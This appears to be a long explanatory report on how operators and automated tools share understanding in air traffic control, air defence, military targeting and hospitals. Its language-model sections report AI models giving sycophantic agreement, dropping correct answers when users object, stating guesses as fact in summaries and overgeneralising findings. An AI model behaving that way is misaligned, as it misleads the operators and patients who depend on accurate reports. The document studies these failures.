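Experts seem to be better at asking the right question. In one experiment, participants read about a bus that took Serb students to college in Kosovo. After US forces reduced its armed escort, daily passengers fell from between 60 and 80 to 10. Most participants recognised the fall as the main problem. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4 per cent of trained novices and 10 per cent of lay people. Only three participants thought of the real reason, which was that the students' mothers were keeping them off the bus.

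The scenario also mentioned complaints about new routes and possible fare increases. A tool could easily have written a plausible summary attributing the fall to those complaints, and a reader who accepted it would have had no reason to ask the experts' question.

The data/frame model describes behaviour better than it predicts it. A person who notices data that don't fit her frame may question the frame or preserve it, and the model does not predict which. The evidence that experts are less prone to fixation was mixed, since they considered more explanations but also tended to be more confident.

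Sieck and colleagues thought that analysis software could not pass understanding directly to analysts, because analysts always interpret its output with their own frames. They had in mind tools that condense large amounts of raw data, such as records of who communicates with whom. A statement like "B is descending normally" comes much closer to supplying a frame, though a controller with the right data and enough time can still reject it.

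### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies each track and fires missiles at those it treats as hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. They also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. That would make two of the eleven targets friendly, or 18 per cent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory also gave and called unacceptable.

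The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

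Several kinds of evidence could have contradicted the symbol, but the crew had none of them.

| Evidence that could have identified the Tornado | Why the crew did not have it |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted query | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its crew did not know |
| A reply to the unencrypted query | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| A wider picture of the air traffic | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
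| The rest of the flight path | They fired first; the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it turned or levelled off |
| Knowledge of Iraq's actual weapons | Their training covered generic threats, and the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world |

The missing reply was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because Patriot's software already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile. The missile symbol and the missing reply therefore both depended partly on the same fault in the Tornado.

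As with the sepsis alerts, if real anti-radiation missiles were much rarer than friendly aircraft coming in to land, the symbol could also be wrong more often than right, even with software that seldom made mistakes. Nobody could expect a crew to work this out in a minute, but the people who set the criteria had time to consider it.

The British board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the contributing factors, along with the broad classification criteria, the faulty equipment and the planning of aircraft routes. It also criticised the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. In a report described by FlightGlobal, US Central Command likewise found that the crew had acted in perceived self-defence and followed procedure.

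The second aircraft was a US Navy jet whose pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Accounts differ on what the crew did. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a misclassification followed by human approval to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the crew were told only to ready their launchers, and that the system, which was in automatic mode, fired once they had done so. If he is right, the crew had both a false classification and a mode problem like those in airliners.

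American reviews put more weight on the balance between people and software. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from Patriot and other sensors. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to follow all the aircraft around them.

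Giving operators a greater role would probably not have saved the Tornado by itself. People already made the decision to fire at it, but they had only a minute to decide and no independent evidence. They needed a working link to headquarters, or a rule that let them wait.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, to how armed forces buy systems and develop software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The broad missile criteria support this view, but the missing codes and communications equipment weaken it, because the Army could have supplied both without redesigning anything.

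### When a language model writes the account

Patriot's interpretation was a symbol, whereas a language model can write a whole account of events, including causes and a forecast. Suppose a controller is about to hand over her sector, and a model summarises the last half hour for her replacement. The record shows that she told B to descend to 33,000 feet, that a pilot repeated the instruction using another flight's call sign, and that B is still at 35,000 feet. The model writes: "B cleared to 33,000 feet and descending."

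This sentence leaves out the decisive item, the wrong call sign. It also presents a wrong guess, that B is descending, as fact. If the replacement then types "So B will pass well below A?", the model may answer yes, which will look like a second confirmation.

All three faults have understandable causes. A language model builds text piece by piece, choosing continuations that are likely given what came before. Aircraft usually descend when controllers tell them to, so "and descending" is a likely continuation. A summary must drop most of the record, and a one-digit difference between call signs is a small detail that is easily lost. The tendency to agree, which researchers call sycophancy, comes partly from a later stage of training in which developers reward answers that people prefer, and people often prefer answers that support their own view.

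Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured the first two faults in medical notes that a language model wrote from consultation transcripts. Clinicians judged that 1.5 per cent of the sentences in the notes contained something the transcript did not support, and that 44 per cent of these errors could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes also omitted relevant information from 3.5 per cent of the transcript sentences, and about one in six of these omissions was serious. At these rates, a note on a 200-sentence consultation would have about one serious omission on average.

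Models can leave out qualifications too. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 machine-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals. When they compared models' summaries with those by human experts, the models' were almost five times as likely to generalise beyond what the study had found. A nurse who reads that a treatment "works" may not learn that researchers tested it only on young adults.

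Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) objected to models' answers to mathematical and medical questions to test whether the models would give in. In about 15 per cent of cases, the objection led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Companies have since replaced the models used in these studies, so today's rates may be quite different. But a hospital or control centre should measure how often a new model gives in this way before relying on it.

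Readers can't easily tell from a statement's tone whether it is a guess or a fact. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) cites research showing that language models' stated confidence does not reliably match their accuracy. It uses the term "confidence laundering" for weak analysis that seems rigorous because of its professional format. A handover note with headings and exact times could mislead a controller in the same way. AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

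The risk depends on what the tool supplies. According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), AI that organises evidence for inspection may help people judge it, but AI that supplies both a conclusion and its apparent justification may leave them less opportunity to judge for themselves. In the handover example, a tool that only organises evidence would list the instruction, the reply and B's current height, and leave the new controller to notice that they are inconsistent.

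### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to a language model's wrong answers. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Shaw and Nave propose AI as a third system that can support or replace the other two. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

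Their three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants, recruited through a university laboratory and online. Each participant answered seven questions, each designed to have an attractive wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

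Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the attractive wrong answer to others, each time with a short justification. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

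In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some participants received 20 cents for each correct answer, were entered in a lottery, and learned after every question whether they had been right.

| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
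| 2: no time limit, frequent AI users | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: 30-second limit, frequent AI users | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3: payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(In the second experiment, frequent users consulted the chatbot at least twice, while the figures without AI cover all participants in that condition. In the second and third experiments, those figures come from one question per person.)

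Participants who received payment and feedback rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group that received neither. But they still did much worse with a wrong AI answer than similarly motivated people did alone. AI access raised confidence. In the first experiment, it averaged 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

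Access to the chatbot could still be worthwhile. If it is right in a share q of cases, the results of the first experiment imply an overall accuracy of 31.5 + 39.5q per cent. When q is above about 0.36, this exceeds the 45.8 per cent that people achieved alone. With payment and feedback, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.53. The calculation assumes that people would use the chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy, which may be untrue. Still, it suggests that people who perform well alone need a more accurate tool for it to help them.

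The experiments are strong evidence that wrong advice makes people perform worse, but weaker evidence that people surrender their judgment. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, and more than half of the answers in the first experiment were wrong even without AI. Some participants who "followed" the chatbot may have thought about the question, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot gave the same answer. Shaw and Nave count all such cases as surrender, and report that people followed the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time when they consulted a faulty chatbot. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8 per cent without AI to 31.5 per cent with the faulty chatbot, is a better measure of the harm.

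The participants also had little at stake, no special training and no raw data to check. Wharton Executive Education (2026) nevertheless says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. The randomised trial in Pakistan described earlier is more relevant to trained operators because it tested physicians. Errors planted in a language model's advice lowered their scores by about 12 percentage points.

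### When a machine adds possibilities

A tool can also suggest an explanation that the operator has not thought of. Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that Google had built for medical diagnosis by giving 20 clinicians difficult cases from a medical journal. Without help, the clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their first ten possibilities 36 per cent of the time. This rose to 44 per cent when they could use internet searches and other standard resources, and to 52 per cent when they could also use the model. The model also led clinicians to write more comprehensive lists.

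The model alone did better still, at 59 per cent, so clinicians must have left out some correct diagnoses it could have given them. The cases also suited this kind of help unusually well, because a journal's account of a case already contains the facts that matter. The neonatal nurse, by contrast, had to notice that the baby was limp before anyone could write it down.

Doctors may not need to form their own view first to benefit from an AI system's analysis. In another randomised trial from 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored about 85 per cent, and those who gave theirs first scored about 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for doctors who used conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was small enough to be due to chance. In both groups, the system also showed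 where its assessment agreed with the doctor's and where it differed, which may have prompted the doctors to compare explanations. The trial doesn't show which order is safer when the AI's analysis is wrong.

### Air operations, drone teams and targeting

Armed forces collect more data than people can examine, which is largely why they want these tools. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Zieliński (2025) writes in *Beyond Automation* that the project greatly reduced analysts' workload and increased detection rates, but that people still had to interpret ambiguous findings. His source is an article on a technology news site, so this is not an independent measurement.

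Some new tools have a narrower job. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an offline language model that answers Brazilian Air Force analysts' questions using passages it retrieves from technical manuals, so that analysts can check the source. In a pilot study, the system and four analysts each scored eight out of ten on a test of the manual's contents, and the system took 7.1 minutes while the analysts averaged 26.5. But nobody tested analysts using the system, and ten questions are too few to compare accuracy. The test also covered knowledge of antennas and radio waves, while the analysts' job is to identify equipment in images.

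One feature of the Brazilian system could make it more likely to agree with its users. When an analyst gives an answer a low rating and adds a comment, the software turns the comment into a rule for later answers. In the researchers' example, a reviewer made a harmless request for numbered lists. An analyst could just as easily tell the system to stop mentioning an interpretation he considers unlikely.

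*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype multi-drone system for search and rescue and for guarding industrial sites. An operator gives an order in ordinary language, one language-model agent divides it into tasks, and others locate places on the map and plan the flights. The operator sees each proposed drone movement and must approve it. Afterwards, a summariser agent writes a short account of what happened.

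The system stores this account and uses it to interpret later orders. If the operator sends drone 5 to a building and then says "now move it to the nearest safe landing zone", the stored summary shows that "it" means drone 5. A mistake in the summary could therefore affect the next order as well as the operator's understanding. Merritt and colleagues expect such tools to help people manage many drones but warn that strong alerts can narrow an operator's attention. Their position paper measures neither effect. *Governing the Transition to Action* proposes ten requirements for language-model support in simulated air traffic control, but it also has no results from controllers using it.

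In targeting, the main risk is that review becomes too quick to catch errors. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, combines data from many sources on one map and helps staff select and assign targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using it believed about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported the same year that one operator could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven (45 seconds each), compared with 30 without it (two minutes each).

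Manson also reported that the corps's soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures come from military staff who spoke to outsiders. They are more than two years old, and the software has probably improved. There is still no public, independent test of how many mistaken targets reviewers catch.

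Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe even shorter reviews. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that software called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. They said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although the military knew that the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other, and outsiders have no records to check them against.

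*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, argues that blame may still fall on the person who gave the final approval, even if the system left little time for real control. The Patriot crew were in that position, though both the British and American reports found they had followed their rules.

The US Air Force has tested software that writes courses of action, or alternative plans for carrying out a task. After a 2025 experiment called DASH 2, it announced that the software had produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as human teams working without it, with similar error rates. After DASH 3 later that year, it reported that 97 per cent of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people had produced in about 19 minutes. These figures are the Air Force's own,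 and the DASH 3 comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several programs against people in general.

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force was more cautious. He said in September 2025 that software in one experiment had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the software's plans might not all be workable and people would still have to check them.

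Checking the plans could take longer than writing them. In DASH 2, according to the Air Force, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours for a single problem. In practice, the software would also have to choose which few plans the officer sees, and the officer could miss a good one because the software ranked it 40th.

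## How do several people and a tool keep the same picture?

The people who run a critical operation often sit in different rooms or aircraft, and a tool may give its output to only some of them. Each person can then have a reasonable account of events that conflicts with everyone else's. That happened on the night of 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

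### The last minute over Überlingen

A Tupolev airliner was taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. TCAS exchanges signals with the same equipment in other aircraft and predicts how close the aircraft will come. It first warns the pilots with "traffic, traffic". If there is still a risk of collision, the two computers select opposite manoeuvres, and a recorded voice orders one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call this order a resolution advisory.

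*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

| Time (GMT) | Boeing crew | Tupolev crew | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Hear "traffic, traffic" | Hear "traffic, traffic", after discussing the other aircraft on their display for over a minute | Has no indication of either warning |
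| 21:34:49 | Are on the same frequency and could hear the controller's call | Hear the controller tell them to descend quickly because of crossing traffic | Has noticed the conflict, too late to keep the required distance |
| 21:34:56 | Hear "descend, descend" and start down two seconds later | Hear "climb, climb" just as they push the nose down | Has no indication of either order |
| 21:34:59 | Are descending | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor in command: "He is guiding us down." | Cannot hear the cockpit |
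| 21:35:03 | Are descending | Hear the instruction again, then that the traffic is to their right (it is to their left) | Reports the Boeing as being at 36,000 feet |
| 21:35:19 | Report a "TCAS descent" by radio | Are descending | Misses the report, because a call from a third aircraft overlaps it |
| 21:35:24 | Are descending faster, as TCAS has ordered | Hear "increase climb". Copilot: "It says climb!" | Is dealing with the third aircraft |
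| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | Believes he has solved the conflict |

The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans, either of which would probably have worked by itself. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The BFU thought the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well.

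The controller did not know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew did not take into account that the other crew had very likely received the opposite order to theirs. TCAS had no data on the controller's instruction.

A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger. His conflict alert went off at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision, and he tried to telephone Zurich. But technicians working there that night had switched off the main lines, and incoming calls did not transfer to the backup. The lines came back 55 seconds before the collision, but the Zurich controller was by then busy with the conflict and the third aircraft, and did not answer.

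The same technical work had put the Zurich radar into a reduced mode that removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screen. Nothing on the screen indicated the change, and the controller did not know about it, so he misunderstood what his equipment would do. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed. He was covering two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years.

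### Rules, software and data links since 2002

Before the accident, the rules on TCAS contradicted one another. International guidance from 1997 was fairly clear that pilots should follow the advisory, but other documents left the choice to pilots, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision 17 months earlier near Yaizu, Japan, when one of two airliners descended on a controller's mistaken instruction despite a TCAS advisory to climb.

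In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow the advisory whatever the controller tells them. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, then consulted its member states on stronger wording. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to do the same unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains a matching rule for controllers. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

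These rules reduce the need for a shared picture. A controller can manage without knowing what TCAS has ordered if he knows that crews will obey it, and each crew can count on the other to obey too. But the controller does not have to stop giving instructions until he receives the pilot's report. At Überlingen that report came 23 seconds after the advisory, once the Boeing's copilot was back in his seat and the frequency was free, and the controller did not take it in.

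Engineers also changed the software. The 2002 version of TCAS could reverse its orders only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. These conditions were never met while the Boeing and the Tupolev descended together. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Reversal* (2025), the next version, 7.1, monitors whether each aircraft is following its orders and reverses them if one is not. Europe has required this version since December 2015, and a regulation from the European Commission (2025) also allows a newer system, ACAS Xa.

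The BFU also wanted aircraft to send advisories automatically to controllers' screens. The evidence that this would be an improvement is weak. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports that the idea proved feasible in simulations in Germany. It remained unclear what controllers should do with the information or how much it would add to safety, partly because the simulator could not reproduce authentic advisories.

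A controller who sees an advisory on his screen may also intervene when he should leave the crew alone, as SKYbrary notes some have done. The displayed advisory can be out of date, because TCAS updates every second, while even a good radar may take nearly five. If TCAS has just changed "climb" to "descend", the controller may still see "climb".

At Überlingen, the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the advisory. A data link could have shown him the advisory a few seconds before that, if he was looking at his screen. The BFU doubted that he could have found a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending. The priority rule seems more useful than the data link because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a screen in time, though it does require pilots to obey the advisory, and sometimes they don't. In October 2014 an Airbus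 crew descending at 3,200 feet a minute received an advisory to descend no faster than 1,000, but increased their rate of descent.

### What joint work demands of a tool

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Feltovich, 2004) sets out what software would have to do to work with people as a colleague does, starting with the commitment to maintain common ground. The Überlingen collision, two years earlier, is a useful test of these demands, although TCAS is far simpler than the software agents the paper is about.

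Team members must be able to predict one another. TCAS is very predictable to anyone who knows its logic, because an order to climb in one cockpit normally means an order to descend in the other. The Tupolev's crew either did not know this well enough or did not think of it in the half-minute they had. Klein and his co-authors also warn that a tool that adapts to its users and circumstances may become harder for those users to predict. This trade-off matters more for AI tools than for TCAS.

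People should also be able to redirect a tool. The Tupolev's pilots could disobey TCAS, but they had no way to inform the system that they had committed to a descent. This is probably the right design for a last-resort system. The BFU pointed out that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS can provide, and discussing it would use up the time left for the manoeuvre. These reasons don't apply to a planning tool that works hours ahead.

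A tool must make its status and intentions obvious to the people who depend on them. TCAS gave the pilots clear orders, but the controller, who also depended on those orders, had to wait for a radio call to learn of them. The Zurich radar failed more seriously because it lost its visual conflict alert and nothing on the screen showed this.

Team members also need ways to notice and repair a misunderstanding, which people usually do by asking a question. The Tupolev's copilot, who sat behind the pilot flying and had no official role on the flight, questioned the descent twice, but the crew kept descending. TCAS responded by ordering a faster climb, without indicating that the Boeing was descending. The later software can make a limited repair by detecting that one crew is not obeying its order and changing the other crew's order.

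The remaining challenges include helping people direct their attention and limiting the effort that coordination requires. Every message takes time to send and attention to receive. The Boeing crew's report was missed because it coincided with a call from another aircraft, so more spoken reports would not necessarily have helped.

The paper is a conceptual essay, and its ten demands do not come from an experiment. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the comparison with a team member and wants designers to build powerful tools that people control. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the four demands above, because a tool with several users has to be predictable and show its state to all of them, whether or not its designers call it a team member.

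### One alert for nurses and doctors

On a hospital ward, a nurse sees a patient many times a day, while the doctor who can order a transfer to intensive care may have patients on several floors. If only the nurse gets an alert, she has to find the doctor and persuade him. If the alert goes only to the doctor, he may not know that the nurse has been worried since breakfast.

Stanford Hospital in California used a tool that combined vital signs, laboratory results and other data from the patient record into a score for the risk of deterioration. When the score crossed a threshold, the tool alerted both the nurse and the doctor, who then followed an agreed procedure for assessing the patient together. Robert Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied the results in four general medicine units.

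The study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients whose scores peaked just above the alert threshold with patients whose scores peaked just below it. These patients were much alike, except that only those above the threshold triggered an alert. A comparison of all patients with and without alerts would have been misleading, because those who triggered alerts were sicker. Of 9,938 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022, 963 had scores close enough to the threshold to be included.

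At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed an emergency team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The plausible range was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true benefit could be very small or very large. The result applies only to patients near the threshold at one hospital. The study had no group in which only the nurse or only the doctor got the alert, so it can't separate the effect of telling both from the effect of the score itself.

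The CONCERN trial tested a tool that uses nurses' behaviour as its data. Nurses often notice that a patient is paler or slightly confused before the vital signs change, and they check on the patient more often. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the software analyses patterns in nursing records, such as how often and when nurses assess a patient. Every hour, it produces a risk score that the whole care team can see. The nurse in the previous section who noticed that a premature baby lay limp might have raised such a score by returning to the incubator, without writing down what worried her.

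The researchers randomised hospital units instead of individual patients because a nurse could hardly use the score for one patient and ignore it for the next. According to NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors, the trial covered 74 units in two healthcare systems and about 60,000 admissions.

| Outcome | Result with the CONCERN score |
|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.55 per cent, against 0.95 per cent with usual care |
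| Length of stay | More than half a day shorter on average |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5 per cent lower |
| Transfers to intensive care | About 25 per cent more likely |

The death rates differ by 0.4 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, which is a large effect for an on-screen score. The raw figures give a 42 per cent reduction, while Columbia's figure of just over 35 per cent is adjusted for differences between the groups. The rates imply only about 450 deaths in the whole trial, and staff knew which units had the score. A second trial elsewhere would be useful, especially because NEJM Clinician describes the record of warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory results as mixed.

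In the Stanford study, transfers to intensive care counted as a bad outcome, and they fell. In the CONCERN trial, transfers rose while deaths fell, presumably because staff got patients who needed intensive care there in time. A hospital that judged an alert only by the number of transfers could reach the wrong conclusion about either tool.

A doctor may also mistake the CONCERN score for independent support for a nurse's opinion. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks more often, which raises the score, so the score partly reflects the nurse's opinion. The Patriot crew had a similar problem when the missile symbol and the missing identification reply both depended on one fault. If a higher score also leads nurses to check more often, those checks could raise it further. The trial suggests that the tool does good overall despite this, but staff should know what the score is based on.

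Neither study reported shared awareness as an outcome. Patients did better, and a common picture is a likely reason, since both tools gave nurses and doctors the same information at the same time. But the score may have helped just by reminding one person to look at the patient. To find out, researchers would have to ask the nurse and the doctor separately how ill the patient was and what they expected to happen overnight, then compare their answers with each other and with what happened.

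### Sharing a sector with a digital controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is testing an air traffic control program, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller, that takes over part of a colleague's work. The program does selected tasks by itself and coordinates with the human controller throughout the operation on who does what, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. DLR reports that in simulations, pairs of one controller and the program managed up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum workload for a sector.

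The "up to" figure is the best result, and it comes from the organisation that built the program. It measures capacity, and the article gives no figures for what the controllers knew about the aircraft the program was handling, which is the main question if the program stops.

Suppose a sector's limit is 40 flights an hour, and the controller and the program together handle 50, of which the program takes 15. If the program fails, the controller would have the usual out-of-the-loop problem with the 15 flights she has not been directing, and she would also have ten more flights than is considered safe for her to manage. The extra capacity is therefore usable only if traffic can be reduced quickly or a second person can step in.

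The same DLR project asked pilots what they needed before they would rely on an AI assistant's recommendation. They wanted to know why the system recommended a course of action and what its limits were. Their answers fit the demand that a tool should make its status and intentions visible, but they are evidence of pilots' preferences and don't show that meeting them improves safety.

### One plan for the whole American airspace

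Bryan Bedford, head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told NPR that none of the agency's facilities can see the entire national airspace in one picture (*The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, 2026). The FAA has given the company Air Space Intelligence an $875 million contract to build a system called SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories. The system is meant to predict congestion and prevent it with small changes to schedules and routes.

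SMART works much further ahead than the conflict-detection tools in earlier sections. According to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, it is meant to spot conflicts and congestion so that controllers can deal with them hours in advance. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News that the software would combine airline schedules with FAA data and could show problems 45 days ahead. One participant in the project said in May that it was not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*).

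Much of the public concern is about jobs. Duffy said of the fear that AI would replace controllers, "that's not gonna happen". The controllers' union has backed the wider modernisation. Its president, Nick Daniels, told NPR (2026) in April that technology that handles routine work lets controllers do more of the critical work. By October public anxiety about AI had grown enough for Rose (2026), in *Do AI and air traffic control mix*, to raise it with Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, who explained how the software works.

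Sceptics also doubt that a tool for airline dispatchers, who plan and follow one company's flights, will work for the busiest airspace in the world. The developer can point to its use at Alaska Airlines. Bret Peyton of the airline told NPR that dispatchers had to be convinced the tool was an aid to their decisions and would not "run rogue", but that they accepted it quickly once they saw results. This is a customer's account, and people can accept a tool without checking it well.

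Controllers in Cindy Hendrikse's survey reported that their systems did not work with one another, and a national picture could help with that. But a common plan also spreads errors. If a storm's forecast track is wrong, every facility will have the same wrong plan, and their agreement will not be evidence that it is right. Controllers will also keep changing routes and heights by radio. Unless those changes reach the planning software promptly, the problem of the unrecorded descent will recur on a national scale.

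These statements also include no measurement of whether facilities have a more accurate common picture. The FAA could measure that by comparing what neighbouring centres expect an hour ahead with what happens, before and after the system is introduced.

### From the emergency call to the hospital

In emergency medicine, the people who need a common picture often never meet. A caller describes the patient to a call-taker, a dispatcher sends the details to an ambulance crew, and the crew hands the patient over to hospital staff. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about this work in the summer of 2025. Nineteen described information getting worse as it passed along the chain, and one compared it to the children's game of telephone.

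The table combines the losses they described with the uses they suggested for AI, such as transcribing speech, recording when things happened and checking people's work.

| Handover | What gets lost | What a tool could carry across | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller to call-taker | Panicked callers and confused bystanders give wrong or incomplete details | The caller's own words, as a recording and a transcript | Poor audio; some AI call tools ask only very basic questions |
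| Dispatcher to ambulance | One code, "injury major", covers both a hurt toe and an amputation; the radio message and the written notes disagree | The transcript beside the code, with a mark where the two conflict | One more screen to read on the way to the patient |
| Ambulance to a colleague elsewhere | The colleague cannot see the patient and hears the findings second-hand | Vital signs and pictures sent directly from the scene | A lost connection, especially in rural areas |
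| Ambulance to hospital | The crew recall findings and treatment from memory; the radio cuts out under a bridge | A record of readings, drugs and actions with times | A missing or wrong entry that looks complete |

These losses can be serious. Several times, one clinician had gone to a patient with reported abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. Another clinician wanted a helicopter for a critically ill patient in a remote area but had no direct contact with the paramedics who were on their way. Someone else relayed the findings, and a paramedic who had not yet seen the patient refused the request for a helicopter.

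The original details are the most important to pass on. "Injury major" is already a summary, and the crew could prepare better if they could also read the caller's words, "his foot is gone". A language model that condenses the call into two sentences adds another retelling and may leave out something important, as happened with the medical notes in Asgari's study. A summary is still useful to someone driving to a patient, as long as a colleague can open the original words.

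The study did not test these uses, and the clinicians had doubts. Nineteen of the 25 worried about accuracy and invented output, and 15 about extra work or distraction. Ten pointed out that a wrong initial entry could lead to later errors. Few had used AI while treating a patient. The sample was also small, entirely American and fairly inexperienced, since 12 of the 25 held the basic qualification and had worked for about two and a half years on average.

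Some problems at the hospital door occur even when no data is lost. One paramedic described arriving with a patient, giving a report and hearing only "waiting room". Sometimes the staff had not listened, and sometimes the report had not made clear how serious the case was. A complete electronic record would help show how serious the case was, but the paramedic would still have to argue for the patient when the staff did not take the report seriously.

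## Do explanations help operators notice when the tool is wrong?

Explanations have often done little to help people catch an AI tool's errors, although researchers have tested this mainly on people reading medical images. Many designers hope that explainable AI, meaning tools that give reasons for their output, will help because an operator who sees a bad reason could reject the output. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration called on developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

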